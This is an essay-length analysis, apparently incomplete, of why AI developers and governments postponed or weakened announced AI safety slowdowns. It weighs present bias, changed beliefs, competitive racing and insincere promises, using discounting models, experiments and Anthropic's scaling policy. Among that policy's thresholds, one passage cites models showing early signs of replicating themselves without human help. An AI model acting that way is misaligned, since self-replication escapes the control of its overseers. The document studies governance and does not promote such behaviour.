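# Why AI safety slowdowns were put off: telling present bias from changed beliefs, competition and insincere promises

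## The question and the four explanations

Between 2023 and 2025, a number of AI companies and governments announced safety measures that would have slowed AI development under certain conditions. Many of them later weakened, postponed or withdrew those measures. People disagree about why. The companies and governments may have wanted a slowdown while it was in the future, but not when the time came to carry it out. They may have learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Their competitors may have left them little choice. Or they may never have intended to carry out the measures.

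A deferred slowdown is a pause, delay or safety requirement announced now to take effect later, either on a set date or when AI reaches some threshold of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to pause scaling its models whenever scaling outran its ability to meet its own safety requirements. In July 2024 the new British government promised in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful AI models (Euronews, 2024).

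Anthropic's promise is an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines the form: if an AI model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work if the safeguards are not ready. The standard example of X is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. By September 2024, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by early 2025. Part of the appeal was that people could agree to the commitment without agreeing on when, or whether, a model would reach the capability. Someone who thought no model ever would could still sign, expecting to do no more than some testing.

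Here, a retreat means any observed weakening, postponement or withdrawal of such a promise, whatever the cause. The cause matters because the remedies differ. For a bias toward the present, the usual advice is to make a binding commitment early, and *Behavioural Macroeconomic Policy* (2019) recommends building such commitments into the way economic policy makers decide. If the actor has learned something, nothing needs fixing, and a binding commitment would do harm. If the cause is competition, binding one company achieves little, and the remedy is a rule that binds all the competitors; the Carnegie Endowment's paper calls for regulation and probably international coordination. If the promise was insincere, the remedy is audits and penalties for breaking promises, so that people who do not mean them stop making them.

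### How present bias undoes a plan

Economists have a standard way to write down how much people value things that come later. In the exponential model, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, each period of waiting multiplies the value of a cost or benefit by a factor δ, which is at most 1. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting adds a second factor, β, which applies to everything except the present. In a lightly simplified version of the notation in *Temptation* (2024), the value at time 0 of a stream of benefits u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on is

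U₀ = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

When β = 1, this is Samuelson's model. A β below 1 gives the present extra weight, which is called present bias. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used the formula to study how consumers save and found that present bias gives them a motive to restrict their own future choices.

Now take a slowdown that costs c at time 1. At time 2 it avoids a disaster of size L that would otherwise happen with probability p, so its expected benefit is pL. (Let p be the chance of disaster once AI has reached the danger threshold. Reaching the threshold then does not by itself change p.)

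At time 0, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so both are multiplied by β. The plan is worth β(−δc + δ²pL), which is positive whenever δpL > c, regardless of β. At time 1, the cost is due immediately and the benefit is still one period away. Going ahead is now worth −c + βδpL, which is positive only if βδpL > c.

The ordinary discount factor δ shrinks the benefit equally in both conditions, so it cannot make anybody change their mind between time 0 and time 1, and we can set it to 1. *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017) and Strack and Taubinsky's *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (2021) make the same simplification. The conditions are then pL > c at time 0 and βpL > c at time 1.

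An actor with β below 1 will plan any slowdown whose expected benefit lies between c and c/β, then drop it when the cost falls due, even if it has learned nothing new. This is a preference reversal. The actor carries out slowdowns worth more than c/β and never plans those worth less than c. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) gives an equivalent description, in which the present counts 1/β times as much as any other period. With β = 0.7, a cost of 8 counts as about 11.4 on the day it falls due.

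Present bias is easy to confuse with plain short-sightedness. A company with a low δ cares little about anything beyond next year, so it would not have wanted the slowdown in the first place. *A Theory of Government Procrastination* (Furusawa and Lai, 2013) makes this distinction for governments. A merely short-sighted government carries out a policy at once or never, while a present-biased one does not want to act today but sincerely hopes that a later government will.

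They also explain how a government can be present-biased even though a cabinet has no personal impulses to control. In their model, two parties alternate in power, and both discount the future exponentially, at the same rate as the citizens. But each party gives full weight to the benefits society receives while that party is in office, and a smaller weight, α, to those society receives while it is in opposition. Since a party might lose any future election, it gives every future period less weight than the present one. In the simplest case, where each party has an even chance at every election, the weight on each future period is (1 + α)/2, so an α of 0.4 gives a β of 0.7. Harstad (2020), in *Technology and Time Inconsistency*, likewise treats fear of losing power as enough to make policy makers inconsistent over time.

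This is more of a guess for companies, because Furusawa and Lai's mechanism depends on elections. But a chief executive who might lose the job, or a laboratory that might run out of money, has a similar reason to favour the present.

It also matters whether the actor knows about its own bias. Economists call an actor naive if it believes its β is 1 when it is actually lower. In *Doing It Now or Later*, Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999) found that naive people put off tasks whose costs come immediately, and that knowing about the bias reduces the delay. A naive company would announce a slowdown in good faith and see no need for a lock. A company that knew its own β would look for a lock or keep quiet. If it instead announced a slowdown without a lock, knowing it would abandon the plan, its promise would be insincere even though it wanted the slowdown.

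### The same retreat, four times over

Suppose the slowdown has cost c = 8, and the disaster has size L = 100 and probability p = 0.10. These numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and 0.10 is not an estimate of the risk from AI. Seen from time 0, the slowdown is worth 10 and costs 8, so the actor announces it, but at time 1 the actor backs out.

| Explanation | Benefit to the actor, seen from time 0 | What differs at time 1 | Benefit to the actor, seen from time 1 | Cost |
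|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | 10 | β = 0.7 now shrinks the benefit and leaves the cost alone | 7 | 8 |
| Belief updating | 10 | p has fallen from 0.10 to 0.07 | 7 | 8 |
| Race pressure | 10 | Rivals carry on, and the slowdown can avoid only 0.7 of the loss | 7 | 8 |
| Cheap talk | 7 | Nothing | 7 | 8 |

With present bias, the reversal happens because the benefit, 10, lies between c = 8 and c/β = 11.4. If β were above 0.8, the actor would go ahead. Now suppose the actor can put the slowdown off by one period and lose nothing by waiting. Acting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 8 = −1. Acting next period is worth 0.7 × (10 − 8) = 1.4, because the cost and the benefit are then both in the future. A naive actor will therefore postpone the slowdown and sincerely promise it again, and may do the same the next time.

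An actor that has updated its beliefs has no such reason to renew the promise, because with p at 0.07 the slowdown is worth less than its cost on any date. This explanation also covers news about the cost. If p had stayed at 0.10 but the actor had learned that the slowdown would cost 11, it would still have backed out. Changing course for these reasons is consistent with the original plan, and Anthropic's 2023 policy explicitly allowed for it. If a model set off one of the company's danger tests and closer analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new test, amend the policy and resume training.

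Race pressure leaves the probability of disaster unchanged, but a company can slow down only its own work. If rivals carry on, some of the danger remains, and the company can avoid only a share κ of the expected loss. A race can also raise the cost of pausing, if customers or researchers leave for a competitor.

In the cheap-talk case, the slowdown was always worth 7 to the actor, too little to pass the actor's own test. The actor announced it anyway because the announcement earned approval and required no sacrifice. The slowdown could still be worth much more to everyone else, since most of a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Such announcements did earn approval. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's interest in such policies and called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's policy. A sincere company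 would have said the same, so the remark is weak evidence either way. Vague promises are even easier to make. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, points out that neither the speech nor its briefing notes indicated what the requirements on developers would be. That left little that anyone could later accuse the government of breaking.

The four retreats look identical, but a law that forced the actor to go through with the slowdown would affect it differently in each case. The present-biased actor would give up 8 for something it had valued at 10 when it thought calmly. The actor with new beliefs would give up 8 for 7. The actor in a race would also give up 8 for 7 if the law bound it alone. If the law bound its rivals too, κ would return to 1 and each of them would get 10 for 8. The insincere actor would face a net loss of 1, and if it had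 known that the promise was enforceable, it would have made it only for approval worth more than 1.

### One inequality, too many unknowns

At time 1, the actor goes ahead if βκpL exceeds c and otherwise retreats. An outsider who sees a retreat learns that the product was too small, but not which factor made it small. In the example, the outsider can infer only that β × κ × p was at most 0.08. A β of 0.7 would be enough to cause the retreat, as would a κ of 0.7 or a fall in p to 0.07. Cheap talk also fits, because an insincere actor faces the same comparison at time 1 and differs only in a private judgement made at time 0. In practice, outsiders do not know c or L either. Observing more retreats of the same kind helps less than one might hope, as Strack and Taubinsky prove for a broad class of choices.

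The explanations can also combine, and then it may be a mistake to look for a single cause. Suppose β = 0.9, κ = 0.9 and p = 0.09, each a tenth below its starting value. Any one of these shortfalls alone leaves the slowdown worth 9, and any two leave it worth 8.1, which is still barely enough for the actor to go ahead. All three together reduce it to 7.3, and the actor retreats. Present bias, new beliefs and the race were each necessary for the retreat, so correcting any one of them would have saved the slowdown. With larger shortfalls, correcting one may not be enough. If β and κ are both 0.7 and p is at its starting value, the slowdown is worth 4.9, and correcting either factor raises it only to 7, so neither a binding promise nor coordination would make it worthwhile alone.

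*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out how far to restrict later choices when a person has present bias but will also get new information. The person wants to save, will be tempted to spend, and will learn something about how much the spending is worth before deciding. The best arrangement would remove all later choice if temptation were the only problem, and would leave every choice open if new information were the only consideration. With both, the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and under conditions the paper specifies, that minimum is the only restriction.

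How much freedom to leave depends on how strong the bias is compared with how much the news can vary. In the model's simplest case, the news makes present spending worth either a low or a high amount. If β is smaller than the ratio of the low value to the high one, the best rule requires the same saving whatever the news. With β at 0.7, for instance, the person is better off with no discretion if the ratio is 0.8, but benefits from some discretion if it is 0.5.

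The equivalent for an AI company would be a minimum set of safety measures that it cannot waive, with freedom to judge whether to do more. This is an analogy, though Amador and colleagues do apply their results to constitutional limits on government spending. Their assumption that the news is private carries over particularly well, and it is the only reason commitment and flexibility conflict. If an outsider could verify the news, a contract could depend on it, and the person would get the benefits of both. An if-then commitment would come close to such a contract if independent testers judged whether the "if" had been met. Most of that advantage disappears when the company runs the tests itself and can rewrite them, as Anthropic could under its 2023 policy.

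A treaty can address present bias and competition at once. *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models environmental agreements between governments that want future policy to be sustainable but are tempted to consume more while in office. These governments have a reason to sign a treaty even apart from its effect on other countries, because it restrains their own later conduct. More countries sign in this model than in one without present bias, especially where domestic politics is unstable and polarized. If AI slowdowns work in a similar way, present bias might make an international agreement easier to reach.

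### When the race was no surprise

Race pressure can explain a retreat only if the actor did not already know at time 0 that its rivals would carry on. If it had known, κ would already have been 0.7 and the slowdown worth only 7, so a sincere actor that had thought the matter through would not have made an unconditional promise. It would have kept quiet or added an escape clause that lets it drop the commitment if a rival not bound by it gets close to building a more capable model. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends such clauses for early voluntary commitments, and a company that invokes one is carrying out its original plan.

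AI developers did know about the race. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a footnote, meant to avoid a "race to the bottom", that barred the company from using other companies' dangerous models to excuse its own. Anthropic could loosen the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. Ordinary commercial competition falls far short of such an emergency. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment paper warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

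So the "collective action problem" that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gave as the reason for no longer making the promise unconditionally was an old one. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a stronger argument than a κ of 0.7, because it puts κ below zero, and then no value of p would justify pausing alone. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

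An actor in a race can have a good reason to make an unconditional promise if it hopes rivals will copy it. Anthropic told the British government that it was adopting its policy unilaterally and would like to see every frontier developer adopt one. Suppose rivals are equally likely to follow or not, and κ is 1 if they follow and 0.7 if they don't. The average is 0.85, so the slowdown is worth 8.5 at time 0 and a sincere actor can promise it. If the rivals then fail to follow, the slowdown is worth 7 and the actor drops it. Competition causes this retreat, but it is also a case of belief updating, because the actor's information about its rivals changed after the promise.

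An actor that blames the race therefore has to show that its rivals behaved worse than it had reason to expect when it made the promise. If they behaved about as expected, the actor either had not thought the promise through or had expected all along to break it.

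## What theory can infer from a changed choice

One way to look for present bias is to ask people what they want for next week, then ask them again when next week comes. If they shift toward whatever is more pleasant right now, they may be present-biased. Researchers have run many such experiments, with food, video rentals, opioids and tedious work. A government or AI company that announces a slowdown and later drops it has also made a choice in advance and then changed it, though outside an experiment.

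But people can learn something in a week that changes their choice. Strack and Taubinsky, in a paper circulated in 2021 and published in 2026, found that if news may have arrived between the two choices, an outside observer can almost never rule out that the person is perfectly consistent.

### Changing one's mind about an apple

In a much-cited experiment, Read and van Leeuwen (1998, *Predicting Hunger*) offered a free snack to 200 people at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, shops and a hospital. Participants chose a snack to receive a week later, either an apple or banana or something less healthy, such as a Mars bar or crisps. The experimenters returned at the agreed time, said they did not know what anyone had picked, and let everyone choose again.

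A week ahead, 99 of the 200 people chose fruit. On the day, only about 34 did, based on the percentages the paper gives for each group. Later writers usually round these figures to 50% and 20%. About 70 of the 99 people who had planned on fruit switched to junk food, and only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit.

Read and van Leeuwen attributed this to present bias and argued that people had not simply misjudged how hungry they would be. Some participants made both choices just after lunch, and others made both in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. Both groups could predict their appetite from how hungry they already were. Even so, 62% of the after-lunch group who had planned on fruit switched, as did 82% of those in the late-afternoon group, though that was only 11 people.

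That is a good reply to one story about appetite. But the time of day is only a rough guide to what somebody will feel like eating, and Strack and Taubinsky offer another story that fits. Suppose that on any given day 20% of people feel so full that they crave something light, and they would enjoy fruit 5 units more than chocolate. The other 80% would enjoy chocolate 1 unit more than fruit. Somebody who doesn't yet know which group they will be in weighs 0.2 × 5 = 1 in favour of fruit against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 in favour of chocolate, and orders the fruit. On the day, four out of five of these people would rather have chocolate. They ordered fruit because having chocolate when full would have been a much bigger loss than having fruit on an ordinary day, so their change of preference isn't a case of giving in to temptation.

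To match the experiment, suppose that 38% of people are unsure a week ahead how they will feel and 62% already know. Everyone who is unsure orders fruit, and so do a fifth of the rest, so 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 50.4% of people order fruit. On the day, 20% want fruit.

The working paper's text says that 38% of people in this example switch from fruit to junk food, but the correct figure is 30.4%. A fifth of the 38% who are unsure turn out to want fruit after all, so only 0.38 × 0.8 = 30.4% switch, which is the difference between 50.4% and 20%. The correction doesn't undermine the argument. In the real experiment, about 35% switched to junk food and 2 or 3% switched to fruit, whereas nobody in the example switches to fruit. Adding a few people with the opposite tastes to the example would account for the switches to fruit.

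### A slowdown as insurance

The same numbers apply to an AI company. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that its next models will be gravely dangerous. Slowing down lowers its payoff by 1 in any case, and avoids a loss of 6 only if the danger is grave. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is more than 1, so the company announces a slowdown.

By the time the slowdown is due, the company has learned how dangerous the models are. Four times in five the danger is not grave, so the company cancels the slowdown. The company has no bias and has made no mistakes, but an outsider who counted announcements and cancellations would see it drop 80% of its safety plans.

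If the company instead has a β of 0.7, then when the slowdown falls due and the danger is grave, it values the benefit at 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, still well above the cost of 1. So it slows down when the danger is grave and cancels otherwise, just as the unbiased company does. Their records are identical for any β above 1/6. Present bias only changes decisions in which the benefit and cost are fairly close, and here the news either raises the benefit far above the cost or reduces it to zero.

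If no news had arrived, the expected benefit would still have been 1.2 when the slowdown was due. The biased company would have valued that benefit at 0.84 and cancelled the slowdown every time.

### The theorem

Strack and Taubinsky prove a general version of this. An actor has a finite list of options. At time 0, the observer learns how the actor ranks them. The actor then sees which of several possible states the world is in, but the observer doesn't. At time 1, the actor ranks the options again. To give the observer the best possible chance, they assume that the observer knows exactly how often each time-1 ranking occurs, as if the same actor had faced the same situation infinitely many times.

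The actor is time-consistent if a single set of values can explain both rankings. Let u(x, s) be the value of option x in state s, and let f(s) be the probability of that state. Then two things must hold:

- At time 1, in state s, the actor prefers the option with the higher u(x, s).
- At time 0, the actor prefers the option with the higher average value, f(1)u(x, 1) + f(2)u(x, 2) + …

The weights in the average have to be the true probabilities. An actor who always underestimates how hard a slowdown will be can therefore fail the test without any present bias. So even a clear failure would leave open whether the cause was present bias or bad forecasting.

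Theorem 1 applies when the options lie along a line and the actor's time-1 preferences have a single peak. For example, the options might be pauses of zero, three, six and twelve months, where the actor has a favourite length and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. This condition always holds when there are only two options.

Under this condition, if the observer knows the full time-0 ranking, the data contradict time consistency only when the actor preferred some option A to another option B at time 0 but prefers B to A in every state at time 1. A preference that reverses 99% of the time is not enough. If the observer knows only part of the ranking, a circular chain of such comparisons can also contradict time consistency.

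The case of two options shows why. Suppose an actor plans to slow down, but when the time comes it wants to do so in only 1% of states. Suppose also that slowing down is worth G more than carrying on in those states and 1 less in the other 99%. The original plan makes sense if 0.01 × G is more than 0.99, which means G must be more than 99. From the rankings, an observer can tell which option the actor prefers but not by how much, so the observer cannot rule out a G of 100. The argument fails only if the actor wants to slow down in 0% of states. The proof for longer lists of options is harder, but it uses the same freedom to choose how strong a preference is.

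For snacks, a G of 100 would be hard to believe, so we could use common sense to infer more than the theorem allows. This is much less true for AI, where the usual argument for slowing down is that an unlikely outcome would be enormously bad.

If we treat the 99 people in the snack experiment who planned on fruit as alike, an observer could use the theorem to reject consistency only if all 99 had switched. About 29 stuck with fruit. Strack and Taubinsky knew of no experiment of this type whose data met the theorem's condition.

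Some sets of options, such as a company's choice between a pause, an outside audit and tighter security, have no natural order. An observer can then reject consistency even if no single pair always reverses, but only by finding two lotteries over the options, one of which is better according to the time-0 ranking while the other is better in every state at time 1. If there are only two possible states, this takes at least six options, and it is of little use in practice.

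If nothing relevant can happen between the two dates, there is only one state, so reversing "in every state" means reversing once, and a single reversal is enough to reject consistency. The inference therefore depends heavily on how much news people get between the dates. One way to check is to run the same experiment on the same people twice. If a stable trait such as β causes the changes of mind, people who switched the first time should tend to switch again. Strack and Taubinsky cite a study of food choices by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger in which the correlation was between 0.2 and 0.33. Squaring those numbers shows that stable differences between people can explain between 4% and 11% of the variation.

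### One set of data, many values of β

Measuring β is harder still. In another of Strack and Taubinsky's examples, a person has to do one unit of unpleasant work, split between time 1 and time 2. At time 0, the person plans to do half on each date. When time 1 arrives, the person does 45% on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and leaves the rest for time 2. This pattern looks like mild procrastination.

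Let x be the share of the work done at time 1. The person then chooses x to minimize

θ₁x^γ + βθ₂(1 − x)^γ

θ₁ and θ₂ are how burdensome the work is on each date, and γ controls how quickly the work gets more unpleasant as it piles up. The observer knows γ and is missing only what the person learned about θ₁ and θ₂, and when. The table gives the β that the observer would infer from the same data under seven assumptions.

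| What the person learns, and when | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both burdens at time 1, independent and equally variable | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| The time-1 burden at the start, the time-2 burden at time 1 | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| The time-2 burden at the start, the time-1 burden at time 1 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| The time-1 burden at time 1, the time-2 burden only later | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Both at time 1, where the second is the first times a random factor | 0.93 | 1.11 |
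| The time-1 burden at time 1, where a heavy burden now predicts a more than proportionally heavier one later | 1.53 | 8.17 |
| The same, but the later burden rises less than proportionally | 0.56 | 0.15 |

All seven assumptions fit the data perfectly. A β of 0.15 would mean extreme present bias, and a β of 8.17 would mean that the person cares eight times as much about the future as about today. Under the formulas in Strack and Taubinsky's supplement, β can be arbitrarily large or small, depending on how closely the burden on one date tracks the burden on the other.

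The reason is that burdens in this example are skewed. Most days turn out a little easier than average, and a few turn out much worse. If the person learns at time 1 how bad the work is today, the news is usually good, and an unbiased person would usually do more than half of the work right away. Only a strong bias would then explain why people did just 45%. If the person instead learns how bad the work will be later, an unbiased person would usually leave more of it for later, so little or no bias is needed to explain the 45%. For an AI company, news about later work might be that better tools will make safety work easier next year, which is a good reason to postpone it.

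Published studies had generally used the assumption in the first row. Strack and Taubinsky returned to one of the best, published by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in 2015. Participants divided tedious tasks, such as transcription, between two dates a week apart. They made one choice a week before the first date and another when it arrived, and either could be the one that counted. They repeated the whole procedure three weeks later, and 80 people gave usable answers throughout.

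Each person's answers give an estimate of that person's β. If β is a stable trait, people with a low estimate in the first round should also have a low one in the second. But the correlation between the two rounds' estimates was −0.08, and the data are hard to reconcile with a true correlation above 0.15. Stable differences in β could therefore explain only about 2% of the variation in how people changed their plans. Careless answers are an unlikely explanation for the low correlation, because the work schedules people chose in advance were close to those they chose on the day (correlations of 0.76 and 0.83).

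Strack and Taubinsky assume that everyone has the same true β and that each person's estimated β is distorted by what that person happened to learn. Good news distorts the estimate in one direction and bad news in the other. Without knowing more about the news, one can say only that the true β lies between the lowest and highest estimates. With the lowest and highest tenths of the estimates left out, the first-round range is 0.66 to 1.12, which includes a substantial present bias, no bias, and a mild bias toward the future.

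None of this rules out present bias. Strack and Taubinsky point out that in most studies people switch toward the more immediately gratifying option, and they doubt that coincidence or selective publication explains this. The insurance story can explain any one experiment, but to explain them all, a similar story would have to be true of chocolate, films and transcription separately, which seems unlikely.

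### Putting a price on the options

Strack and Taubinsky describe a solution, which is to have the options "priced out". In the snack example, researchers would ask people how much money they would give up to get the snack they prefer. The money comes out of a payment due at a later date, whether people answer a week ahead or on the day, so impatience about money does not distort the comparison.

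Suppose that a week ahead somebody would give up $1 to have fruit instead of chocolate. On the day, 80% of the time they would give up $1 to have chocolate, and 20% of the time they would give up $5 to have fruit. On average, then, fruit is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = $0.20 more to them than chocolate. A consistent person would have offered $0.20 in advance, not $1. The rankings are the same as in the earlier example of people who feel too full for chocolate. They proved nothing there because the observer was free to make up how strong each preference was, but here the prices show it.

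Proposition 4 gives the conditions under which this works in general:

- The value of the option and the value of the money simply add up.
- The range of prices is wide enough for the actor to put a price on every option.
- The observer knows how the value of money depends on the amount. For small sums, it is reasonable to assume that $2 is worth twice as much as $1.
- The news that arrives between time 0 and time 1 does not change what money is worth to the actor.

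If these conditions hold, the observer divides the price the actor set at time 0 by the average price at time 1. This ratio is 1 for a consistent actor. In a 2019 experiment, Augenblick and Rabin asked people how much they would need to be paid, at a later date, for a tedious task. The ratio there equals β. When people answer in advance, the work and the pay are both in the future, so β applies to both and cancels out. When they answer on the day of the work, β applies only to the pay, so they ask for 1/β times as much. If somebody asks for $8 in advance and an average of $10 on the day, their β is 0.8.

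This is very useful because the observer does not need to know what the news was. Good and bad surprises about the task show up in the time-1 prices and average out. But the result depends almost entirely on the last condition, which is easy to accept for a few dollars and a choice of snacks. It would probably fail for large sums far in the future, since people may learn in the meantime that they are richer or poorer than they thought. The tests discussed later address whether a company or a government has anything that could serve the same purpose as money does here.

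### Leaving it to the last minute

Deferred slowdowns often come with a date, so when an actor acts might seem informative. For example, a company that promises a safety policy within a year and publishes it in the final week looks like a procrastinator.

*Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) models a person who must finish a task before a deadline or face a penalty. The net cost of doing the task varies randomly from day to day, but its distribution stays the same. Each morning the person sees that day's cost and decides whether to do the task or wait. Waiting is sensible when plenty of time is left, because a lower-cost day may come. As the deadline approaches, fewer days remain, so people in the model accept higher costs and become more likely to do the task, whatever their degree of present bias, β.

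Conversely, Heidhues and Strack consider patterns in which the chance of finishing the task, for those who have not yet done so, never falls as the deadline approaches. They prove that for every such pattern, and any β and δ, some distribution of daily costs makes a person with those preferences produce exactly that pattern, provided the person is either fully aware of their own bias or completely unaware of it. If costs vary a lot, waiting for a low-cost day is worth more, and this can produce the same delay as any amount of procrastination.

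In one example, two drivers each have thirty days to pay a parking fine. One has no present bias (β = 1), while the other is present-biased (β = 0.8) and has a somewhat different distribution of costs. Their chances of paying differ by less than 0.5% on each day, and each has about a 73% chance of paying on the last day if they have not already paid.

Assuming a standard shape for the payoff distribution does not solve the problem, because the estimate of present bias then depends on the shape chosen. In a second example, the person has five days and no present bias (β = 1), and the observer knows the true mean and variance of the payoffs. The true distribution is uniform, but an observer who assumes a normal distribution estimates a β of 0.82. The estimate is 0.63 with a Laplace distribution and 0.56 with an extreme value distribution. Most of the wrong models fit so well that an observer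 with a realistic amount of data would have trouble noticing the mistake.

AI policies often have a series of deadlines instead of one, particularly after a postponement. The proof does not cover this case, because people's willingness to act rises before each deadline and drops after it. In *A Note on the Identification of Present Bias and Forgetting*, Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider (2023) examined this case using numerical examples in which a further penalty falls due every twenty days. Adjusting the costs did not make a person with a β of 0.8 match an unbiased person exactly, but it brought them so close that no one could distinguish them using a realistic set of data.

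Observing many different decisions, rather than the completion of one task, does not help much either. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) shows that for any β and δ, there are preferences that explain all of a person's choices. An observer can learn more by finding two situations in which an option has the same immediate benefit but different later consequences. Two such comparisons are usually enough to narrow β and δ down to a few possible pairs. In practice, though, the data determine the product βδ quite precisely but provide little information about β or δ alone. Even good data on AI slowdowns might therefore not distinguish an actor that sincerely plans to slow down later from one that never cared much about the future.

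### Who accepts a lock?

Another approach is to look at who is willing to bind themselves. Somebody who gives up future options and gets nothing for it now presumably does not trust their future self. Abbring and colleagues think this may be more promising evidence. An early version of Heidhues and Strack's paper, *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019), treats self-imposed deadlines as a conservative sign that people know about their own inconsistency, meaning that some people who know about it will not set deadlines.

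People who are naive about their present bias do not ask for a binding promise, and anyone who expects new information has a reason to stay flexible, biased or not. In the insurance example, a binding promise to slow down whatever happens is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 to the company. If the company stays free to decide later, it will slow down only when the danger is grave, which is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1. The unbiased company refuses the binding promise. So does a company with a β of 0.7, because it knows it will slow down in a grave case anyway. A company accepts only if its β is below 1/6 and it knows this, because it would never slow down without the promise.

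People also accept commitments for reasons other than present bias. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members could choose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they went to the gym at least a certain number of times in the next four weeks. When the target was 12 visits, 49% chose the conditional payment. On the face of it, about half of them knew that they needed an incentive to go.

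But the experimenters also offered people $80 if they went to the gym less often than the target, and between 27% and 34% accepted. It is hard to see this as a strategy for self-control. Carrera and colleagues reported in a later version that about half of the people who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. They think that many people misjudge what such contracts are worth, and that some may feel social pressure to say yes.

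The members of this group were strongly present-biased. Carrera and colleagues used a price-based method to estimate an average β of 0.55, while the members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. Yet these estimates had little connection to who accepted a contract. When the experimenters told some members how often they had actually been going, and warned them that people tend to overestimate this, those members became more aware of their bias and less interested in the contracts. They may have realized that they would probably miss the target and lose the $80.

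Strack and Taubinsky also checked whether commitments could narrow down β in the 2015 work experiment, where participants could restrict their later choices. In the first round, the range for β was 0.44 to 1.11 among those who wanted the restriction and 0.73 to 1.13 among those who did not. The average estimates were 0.86 and 0.96, so wanting a restriction hints at present bias, but either group could have had a large bias or none.

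What somebody does after accepting a commitment is not conclusive either. *When Commitment Fails* reports a field experiment in which low-income customers chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Of these customers, 55% broke the plan and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalties too low to change their behaviour. An AI company that breaks a weak safety commitment may likewise have been sincere but misjudged how much pressure it would face.

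Companies and governments have motives that gym members do not. A company might accept a binding rule because the rule would also bind its rivals, or because accepting it is good publicity. It might refuse because its lawyers oppose all such rules. I would not infer much about β from either answer, and a company's opposition to a binding law does not prove that its voluntary promise was insincere.

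### One actor, observed once

All these results assume the observer has far more information than anyone has in the case of AI. The theorem assumes that the observer knows every ranking the actor might have had at time 1, but a single retreat reveals only one of them. To reject consistency, the observer would have to know that the actor would also have retreated in all the situations that could have arisen but did not.

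If ten companies promise to slow down and all ten back out, that is close to "always" only if the companies got independent news. In the insurance example, ten unbiased companies that each got independent news would all cancel with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But AI companies read the same research and watch the same models. If they all get the same news, the probability that all ten cancel is 80%, so the ten retreats count as one observation.

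A single reversal is enough if there is evidence that nothing relevant changed between the promise and the retreat. That might be believable if an actor dropped a promise within days. It is much harder to argue for promises made in 2023 and dropped a year or more later, when AI systems, their costs and what people knew about their dangers had all changed.

A broken promise can also reveal more if the promise spelled out its conditions. Strack and Taubinsky compare their results with an older line of theory in which the observer can see the state of the world and knows what the actor planned to do in each state. Consistency is then a much more demanding standard, and the observer can see when an actor fails it. An if-then commitment is a plan of this kind. If a model reaches the stated capability and the company carries on without the safeguards, the company cannot explain this by saying that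 the capability might never have arrived. It can still argue that the capability turned out to be less dangerous than it had thought, or the pause more expensive, unless the promise dealt with those possibilities too. Breaking a promise therefore reveals more when the promise covered more of what the company might later learn.

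## What AI companies promised, what they changed and the reasons they gave

AI companies' safety policies are some of the most detailed promises available. Anthropic's policy is the easiest to compare across versions, because the company keeps old versions online and logs the changes. It had issued nine by July 2026.

The date of a policy change matters as much as its wording. If present bias leads companies to weaken their promises, we would expect them to do it when keeping those promises starts to require a sacrifice. A company that redesigns its policy for other reasons could do it at any time.

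### A promise with a forecast attached

Anthropic (2023) built its policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed its models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to replicate themselves without human help.

Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, from thieves who might copy them. Its security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights and even governments could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could release the model only after experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

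Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two. On 22 May 2025, 20 months after the promise, Anthropic announced that it had put the ASL-3 standards into effect for a new model, Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). Anthropic had therefore expected the obligation to be difficult and to arrive at about that time.

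### Three revisions before the first deadline

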